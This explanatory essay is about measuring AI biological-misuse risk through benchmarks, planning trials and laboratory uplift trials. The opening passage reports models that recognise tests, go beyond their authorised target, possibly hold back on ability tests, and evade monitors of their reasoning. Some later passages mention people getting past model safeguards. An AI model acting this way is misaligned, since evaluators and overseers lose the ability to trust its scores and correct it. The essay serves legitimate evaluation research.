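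A model that recognises a test might also change its behaviour. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should consider the result alongside the evidence that the model notices evaluations. Astra's score of zero could mean that it behaves better than Sol, that it recognises the test, or both.

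According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's November 2026 system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test could look safer than it is on a test of behaviour, or less capable on a test of ability if it deliberately holds back. These findings weaken the case for treating a flat score as proof that ability has not improved, though they do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on biology or hacking.

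### Errors that raise a score or hide a change

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data, makes the model look stronger. Prandi and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. In a comparison with an older reference model, contamination usually exaggerates the newer model's relative ability, and so its apparent risk. Questions published in 2024 could be in the training data of a 2026 model but not a 2023 one, and part of the apparent increase in ability would then come from memorization.

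High scores on public tests can still reflect real skill. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which was built on known software flaws, so OpenAI made another test from recently disclosed ones. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised. Contamination may have added some points to the ExploitBench score, but it does not account for the model's ability to find and use new flaws.

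Automated grading can understate or overstate a model's risk. Jin and colleagues had a language model grade other models' answers on chemical and biological misuse, and three experts graded a sample of the same material. On 100-point scales, the automatic grades were 23.8 points above the experts' for how well a model resisted manipulation, which makes a model look safer, and 18.4 points above for how usable its harmful answers were, which makes it look more dangerous. The automatic grades preserved the experts' order moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, so Jin and colleagues use them only to rank models. A developer that compared such a grade with a fixed limit could be wrong by about 20 points.

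The think tank RAND had similar difficulties grading laboratory instructions. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, built an automatic grader and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. One problem was writing a marking scheme that accounts for the order of the steps, which is important in laboratory work.

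Benchmark saturation hides changes in model ability. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, estimated task difficulty and model ability together, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. They found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide information about leading models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that experts think are most relevant to real risks.

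An average over the whole test conceals large gains on the hardest questions. Suppose every leading model solves the same 80 of 100 questions. If a new model raises the success rate on the other 20 from 25% to 75%, the total rises only from 85% to 95%. A reader would see a modest improvement, although the success rate on the hard questions had tripled. Developers could avoid this problem with almost no extra work by reporting results on the hard questions separately.

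### The Virology Capabilities Test and its experts

The best-known comparison between models and human experts in this field comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took it. The significance of that result depends on how the test works.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test meant to measure the practical advice that scientists get from colleagues and seldom find in textbooks. At least 68 virologists, with an average of almost six years of research experience, submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

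The virologists in the human baseline answered questions matched to the areas in which they considered themselves most competent. Ho and Berg note that the virologists had internet access. They averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. The 94% figure comes from comparing o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test was available.

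All-or-nothing marking explains much of why specialists scored only 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Suppose each question has seven statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who judges 80.6% of the statements correctly would get only 22.1% of the questions right, and someone who judges 88.9% correctly would get 43.8%. On these assumptions, o3 scored twice as high as the experts by being about eight percentage points better on each statement, which is a real advantage but doesn't make it anywhere near twice as good at virology.

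Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that language models may be reproducing the collective opinion of the whole field, having absorbed its papers, patents and forum posts. Each answer in the key is a consensus among a few virologists, and individual experts were worse than expected at guessing it. The collective opinion is useful to somebody with a failed experiment because it is usually right, but SecureBio found a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the key. As models surpass the experts who write the answers, it gets harder to tell a model's mistake from a mistake in the key. Faulty keys can also distort other measurements. When the Princeton researchers removed wrongly graded tasks from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent looked better at predicting its own success.

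Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert SecureBio had tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% that summer, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61% in November. The human baseline can therefore no longer distinguish between the leading models. The test has also changed, and the version from which Reflection AI took Beam's text-only questions has 279 questions in total, so scores from different reports are only roughly comparable.

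Answering these questions is also a smaller task than a virologist's job. The question writer has already noticed that something was wrong, worked out which details matter and often supplied a clear picture. A novice in a real laboratory might do none of this. SecureBio replies that tutorials and the models themselves can get a novice to the point of being stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems that virologists expect an unguided person to fail at. This is a good reason to take the scores seriously, and it makes the VCT more informative about misuse than a science quiz such as WMDP, as Ho and Berg also conclude.

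But someone still has to carry out the advice. Ho and Berg discuss two obstacles that sceptics emphasise. One is manual skill that people acquire only through practice. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overrate manual skill, and point out that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Written questions can't settle how much either obstacle matters, which is why researchers run trials with people in real laboratories.

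SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. These opinions are only suggestive, and none of the virologists asked was using language models at work.

### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping the questions private is the obvious protection against contamination, and both benchmarks that did well on longevity in BenchRisk keep something secret. But outsiders then cannot check the questions or repeat the test. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. In a trial on acquiring biological weapons, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but the report did not give its range.

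An independent organisation that holds the questions and tests every developer's models with them can reduce this problem. The questions are still not fully secret, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Somebody also has to pay for new questions when the old ones leak or become too easy.

Better reporting takes fewer resources, and developers could improve theirs a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked reports from spring 2025 against a list of details that a reader would need. For any one evaluation, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partially met no more than 5 of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23. The American draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, gives recommendations for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing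 and reporting the results.

NIST AI 800-3, a companion document on uncertainty from February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse, as NIST's *New Report* explains. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, because the test's questions may happen to suit one of them. A developer assessing misuse nearly always needs generalized accuracy, since no attacker will ask exactly the questions in the test.

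NIST AI 800-3 also proposes estimating model ability and question difficulty together. This gives narrower confidence intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data and more statistical skill. NIST applied it to 22 leading models and found that GPQA Diamond's own difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This adds to the doubt about whether people can reliably choose an easier task for a rule-out test.

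No confidence interval corrects for refusals, contamination or a model that holds back. It can put a very precise range around the wrong number.

Agent tasks are closer to the actual work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces ABC-Bench, in which models design DNA fragments, try to get them past screening and write code for a laboratory robot. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. On average, its versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance, which is much better evidence of usefulness than correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

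These tasks have most of the old faults and a few new ones. They take longer to build and run, so there are fewer of them and the scores are noisier. Models also refuse them more often, and GPT-5.5 refused so much of one protein-design test that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from it. The tasks also become too easy, and leading models already beat the median expert on ABC-Bench. A high score doesn't always mean a practical threat. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on the screening task came from a known method that works against a commercial screening algorithm, but SecureBio judged that a malicious person would find the method inconvenient to carry out.

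## Trials in which people work with a model on screen

Even the most realistic agent tasks don't include a human user. A model may be able to rebuild a biological tool from a published paper, but its score doesn't show whether an untrained person would think to ask for that, notice a mistake in the result or know what to do next. The cheapest way to find out is a trial in which people do all the work at a computer.

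### How such a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, usually novices, and give them all the same tasks. One group, ideally chosen at random, can use a model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Participants submit written answers or plans, which graders mark against a fixed scheme without knowing which group the work came from. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores, or their ratio.

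Such a trial captures much that a benchmark misses. Participants may ask the model poor questions, reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The internet group also shows how much people can do without the model. Suppose a model working alone scores 60% on a set of questions. If novices score 50% with the internet and 55% with the model, the model adds little. If they score 5% with the internet and 40% with the model, it adds a great deal, although its own score is still 60%.

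Some weaknesses of these trials are hard to remove. Participants know whether they have a model, since a model has no placebo, and this may affect how hard they try. It is also getting harder to give a control group the internet without AI, and Zhang and colleagues had to tell theirs to search in a way that avoided Google's AI summaries. The trials measure what AI adds to the internet, which is more than the newest model adds to the one before. Developers usually mean the latter by "marginal risk", because a real novice already has access to earlier models.

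Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and found methodological problems throughout the study process. The remedies they describe include standard libraries of tasks and evaluation software with recorded versions. Both would make it easier to tell whether two trials have different results because of the models or because of how researchers ran the trials.

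### The early null results

The best-known early trial is a RAND study of models from summer 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of three play malicious groups and write plans for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. The 12 main teams were split evenly across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, a different one for each team.

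Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, half of them judging the biology and half the operation. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for its operation and 1 for its biology gets 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. The lower score makes sense for an attack that needs both parts to work.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. This p-value covers only the 12 main teams, although people sometimes quote it for all 15 that took part.

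Twelve teams are too few to show that the models were useless. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, and a gain of 0.8 would be nearly a quarter of the internet teams' average. Scores also seem to have depended much more on who was on a team than on whether it had a model. Of the three extra teams, all of which had models, two had little background in biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The third was skilled at getting past safeguards and came first, with 5.24, though fewer experts marked its plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues credit its success in biology mainly to careful reading of published research.

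Safeguards also affected the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. The trial therefore measured what the teams could get from the models with safeguards on, which may be much less than the models could have provided without them. None of the 15 plans reached the satisfactory range.

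In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 involving 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Walsh (2024) argued that RAND's study and another early experiment should not be considered conclusive and were more useful as a guide to designing better research.

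Anthropic's first trial, also in 2024, took place in a laboratory, unlike these. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes it as a pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, even without Claude, which left little room for a model to help. The pilot is better evidence that beginners can do simple laboratory work than that models don't help them.

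### Anthropic's planning trial of 2025

The results began to change with the 2025 models. That March, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that its latest model had given novices some uplift in a small study, but the best plan written with the model still contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

Anthropic ran a similar trial for the release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 two months later. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's and reported uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and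 2.53 for Opus 4.

These ratios compare scores for participants' plans, so an uplift of 2.53 doesn't mean that a novice with Opus 4 is 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. Opus 4 added 38 percentage points, and if the control group had scored 50%, the same gain would have given a ratio of only 1.76.

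The small groups make the ratios imprecise. Anthropic gives the control and Opus 4 averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the ±13% is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a margin of error for the average, the interval is wider. Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below that, but close enough that Anthropic did not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which was sensible given the uncertainty.

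The trial is particularly useful for judging benchmarks because Anthropic published other scores for the same two models. The table also includes a coding result from *Anthropic debuts new Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus models*. In the virology tasks, the model works as an agent without a human user, and the figures come from five attempts.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
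| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| First long virology task | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Average plan score of novices with the model | 42% | 63% |
| Uplift ratio | 1.70 | 2.53 |

Opus 4 came out ahead of Sonnet 4 on the long virology tasks, as it did in the trial, although the first two rows alone would suggest that the models are equally helpful to a novice. This fits the idea that planning a project draws on the ability to keep long work coherent, which short questions hardly test. But this is a single comparison between two models, and the novices used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one.

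The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored higher than Sonnet 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test, but its uplift ratio was lower, at 1.53 (after Deloitte regraded the plans with an updated marking scheme) compared with 1.70 for Sonnet 4. With such small groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's results probably distinguish Opus 4 from the two Sonnet models, but they don't show which Sonnet model gives more uplift.

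The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a tally called *Human uplift trials* in July 2025. It lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

### Later planning trials

Anthropic's later trials used participants with more expertise. In a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5, aimed at Anthropic's next danger level, participants with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs earned 0.64 of the available marks with a model and 0.37 without one, and none of their plans was fully workable. That ratio, 1.73, is lower than Opus 4's with novices, but this isn't evidence that the newer model helps less, because the tasks were different and people who score 0.37 without a model cannot triple their score when the maximum is 1.

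The largest planning trial so far comes from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, the firm that drew up the marking scheme for Beam's trial. The trial tested an Amazon model before its release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports on 527 non-experts, spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Most had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the field.

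Amazon used three groups. The first wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, the second group worked only without the model, and the third had it from the start. This separated the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale, in both kinds of comparison.

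Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon found the least uplift in biology, the field where people usually worry most about language models. In at least one field, using the model significantly raised scores on one task and significantly lowered them on the other, where the two tasks were writing a plan and revising one. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and a repeat of the test no longer showed material uplift.

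The chemical results show that a model can give good instruction without helping people much. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of cases, yet the participants' plans did not improve meaningfully. The internet may have helped the control group nearly as much, or participants may have failed to use what the model told them. A developer who graded only the model's answers would have been much more alarmed than one who compared the plans.

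Amazon's result for biology doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The trials tested different models, Anthropic's participants had up to two days with Claude, and a rule as strict as Amazon's will miss some gains that would show up in a simple ratio. Graders in both trials also had to guess whether a plan would work, because nobody could carry one out.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues used existing tests instead of attack plans. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, ran it with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. The tests allow a direct comparison between novices with the internet, novices with models, models alone and, on four of the tests, human experts.

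Ten of the 57 participants had no scientific background and held degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written questions, with access to models on some tasks but not others. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and some programming experience. They took the longer computing tasks, and each person usually did one task, either with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, later, Claude Opus 4. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web.

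The eight sets of tasks were the six in the table plus the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology. They ranged from multiple-choice questions to a single long virology project. Participants had six hours per task in World-Class Biology and an hour and a half in the molecular biology test.

| Task set | Time allowed per task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
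|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | – | 27.8% | – |
| ABC-Bench (DNA fragment task) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. This is a large effect, but novices with models were still wrong more than four times out of five.

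The novices beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The exception was molecular biology, where novices scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%. The comparison somewhat favored the novices, who could spend an hour and a half on a question for which experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Their advantage might shrink or disappear if both groups had the same time.

Long-Form Virology was the exception. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, which Scale AI thinks probably reduced the benefit of having a model. If so, much of a model's usual advantage comes from finding the right source. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a single task with about 15 participants, whose instructions accidentally omitted a required part.

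The finding that 89.6% had little difficulty with safeguards is also weaker than it sounds. Researchers used a language model to search participants' written comments for certain themes, and they counted everyone with a model who gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The figure may therefore include people who met obstacles but didn't mention them. The method also seems noisy, since it recorded refusals by models for 22.1% of the control participants, who weren't supposed to use any. And many of the questions leave out explicitly hazardous content, so a well-designed safeguard shouldn't block them. The result does suggest that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely stopped novices from getting help with the skills these tests cover, but it is much weaker evidence about openly dangerous requests.

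### Why novices did worse than the models they used

On most of the tests with enough data, the best model working alone beat the novices who had models, so the novices could have scored higher by copying its answers. The best model scored 49.2% on molecular biology and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while the novices scored 25.3% and 42.2%.

But the participants couldn't know which model was best, because that is clear only after the answers have been marked. They had several models that often disagreed, and no expertise to choose between them. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers. A fairer comparison is with the average model, and on the pathogen test the novices scored almost the same, 41.3% against the average model's 41.1%. Part of the reported gap therefore arises because participants didn't know which model to trust.

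The rest seems to come from the way people used the models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most participants tried to verify what they read, but a novice who checks a correct answer against a web page they don't understand well may end up rejecting it. Novices were also bad at recognising their own mistakes. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. This overconfidence matters more in a real project than on a test, because an unnoticed mistake can ruin all the later steps.

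Humanity's Last Exam is the one test on which people with models clearly did better than the models alone, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. People may add something on open-ended questions, but some participants found the test's questions posted in full online, which could also explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the test early for that reason. Only 18 questions remained, each with one participant, which is too few to conclude much from.

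### A medical parallel, and which way the errors run

A much larger trial tested the same problem in medicine, with no connection to misuse. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, asked 1,298 members of the British public what might be wrong in ten medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

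Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models chose the right care in 56.3% of cases alone, and their users did so in less than 44.2%. Both the users and the models made mistakes in the conversations. Users often gave the model incomplete information, and they did not always pick out the right condition when the model suggested it among several. Neither exam-style medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these failures.

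The parallel is limited because someone planning an attack might work for months, whereas these participants had a short conversation about an imaginary illness with models that are now old. The difference from Zhang and colleagues' result is still informative. Their participants started with a precise written question, and 80.5% asked a model for a direct answer to an important part of it. The medical participants had to decide which details mattered, as a patient does but an exam candidate usually doesn't.

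A model's score on its own can greatly overstate how much it helps a novice. Uplift measured with benchmark questions may also overstate how much a model helps with a real project, because these questions resemble tasks that models already do well and, as in the Virology Capabilities Test, the problem is already defined. Participants in planning trials have to define more of the problem themselves, and those in laboratory trials more still.

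Developers can't account for the user by lowering benchmark scores by a fixed fraction, because the gap between a model's score and its users' scores varies too much. Novices reached about half of the best model's score on molecular biology and 70% of it on LAB-Bench, while in the medical study access to a model that was nearly always right gave people no measurable benefit. The gap may also shrink as people get used to working with models, or as models get better at getting missing details from users. A developer who applied a gap measured in 2025 to a new model could therefore underestimate how much it helps.

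## Trials in the laboratory

In a laboratory trial, participants do the work that they would only describe in a planning trial, and researchers can measure whether it succeeded. Such trials are rare because they need equipment, safety staff and weeks of people's time. No responsible researcher would let novices practise on a dangerous pathogen, so the trials use harmless materials and tasks that require some of the same skills.

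### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest of these trials between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. After four hours of training in how to use models, 76 participants were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

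The five tasks were measuring out very small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a sample of RNA. Together they imitate parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Scientists checked each sample against set criteria without knowing which group it came from. Hong and colleagues declared in advance that their main measure would be success at all three core tasks, which were growing the cells, joining the DNA and producing the virus.

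| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On the main measure, it did slightly worse, with four people completing the core tasks compared with five in the internet group.

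The p-value for the main measure is 0.759. Nine people completed the core tasks, and if the models made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of them in the model group about 76% of the time. One would expect this result from useless models, but with only nine people, one could easily get it from fairly useful models too. The test would have found a significant benefit only if at least eight of the nine had been in the model group.

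Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting many more participants to finish. Their pilot work suggested completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group, and outside forecasters also expected the models to give a clear benefit. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

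The few successes also tended to come from the same people. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group managed both to join DNA and to produce the virus. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both. Misuse depends more on such people than on the average novice, and nine are too few to show whether models help the most able novices.

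### What the smaller steps add

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who gives up at an early step also misses all the later ones, so one group's early lead carries over to later steps.

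A method called ordinal regression accounts for this by using only the furthest step each person reached. For each task, it estimates an odds ratio, which is above 1 if people with models tended to get further than people without them. Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which starts from a rough assumption about plausible effects and updates it with the data. The updated, or posterior, probability that the odds ratio was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

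These are probabilities that the models helped by any amount, however small. With a starting assumption this weak, 96% is about as strong as a one-sided p-value of 0.04, and 81% is about as strong as 0.19. So the models probably helped people get further, but the evidence for any one task is modest. The clearest gain in speed was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner.

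Because completion rates were so low, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combines all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, even though fewer people in the group with AI access completed them. The estimate can still be above 1 because the method assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so tasks with many successes influence the estimates for tasks with few. This assumption is reasonable, but much of the apparent benefit depends on it.

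For work on a screen, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues reported a 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy with models, including several of the same ones. The interval excludes an effect of that size on a typical laboratory task.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real project, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But it was also harder in some ways, because they had only 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for advice, even on an internet forum. METR, whose staff helped run the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what models would add in the real world.

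Participants may not have made the best use of the models either. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. A picture of failing cells can be far more informative than a novice's description. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but that comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

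### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial points in the other direction. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. They had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein.

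Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues give a total of three for the control group, but their breakdown adds up to two. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial did not measure what either group could have done alone.

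The researchers' observations are more useful than the count. In early sessions, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text-based o1 mostly avoided this mistake, but its answers were so long that people lost time reading them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials of this kind should concentrate on how models help or mislead people rather than aim for statistical significance. That seems too pessimistic, since a developer deciding on safeguards needs some idea of the size of the effect. Their advice on choosing tasks is better. A task should be so hard that few people can do it without AI, and it should have separate stages, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. But as Active Site's trial shows, when a task is too hard for nearly everyone, researchers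 learn little about either group. Separate stages reduce this risk because every participant provides evidence about every stage.

### What the models told the novices

The failures in Active Site's trial could have come from poor lab technique or from bad advice. To find out which, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reconstructed each participant's progress from the trial's data and read the conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked closely at the DNA task because its early part needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

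Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Many of the 56 people had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right. Only 12 people then completed the task, so counting all 56 requests as correct made it seem that most of the failures had happened during the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks to check which pieces they had used in their last attempt.

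| Outcome for people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable design but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a laboratory success rate of 41% compared with the 21% implied by the original count. More people failed because their design was bad than because they did poor laboratory work on a good one.

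Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%. The people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case the others would have done worse even with a good design. But some of the 29 may have spent weeks on a wrong design before finding the right one, and then run out of time.

By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the share of the model group that completed the task. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, and 35 of the 60 would still have failed.

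The models' mistakes are a problem for anyone who relies on benchmarks. Hong and colleagues had chosen these models for their high scores on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of questions about joining DNA, but they often gave novices the wrong answer to a practical problem about joining DNA.

One reason is that novices' questions often lack the detail and expert vocabulary of benchmark questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. They also found that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that had hindered participants most, and that the advice is more accurate than it was during the trial.

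Mistakes also accumulate over a project. Suppose a task involves five decisions, and a novice follows a model's advice on all of them. If the advice on each decision is right 80% of the time, the novice gets all five right only 33% of the time. If the model improves to 95% on each decision, that figure rises to 77%. A fairly small gain on a benchmark could therefore mean a large gain for a novice, unless bench work is what holds them back.

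The transcripts could also serve as a cheap new test. Evaluators could put the novices' own questions, gaps and misunderstandings included, to each new model and check its advice. This would be more realistic than using experts' questions, but it would not test how the novice reacts to the answer.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Some people read the trial as confirming that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, argues that finding instructions was never the difficult part, since scientists have published methods for most of the relevant techniques. On this view, beginners lack the manual skill and intuition that come from years of laboratory work. If so, a model that gives better instructions removes only a small obstacle.

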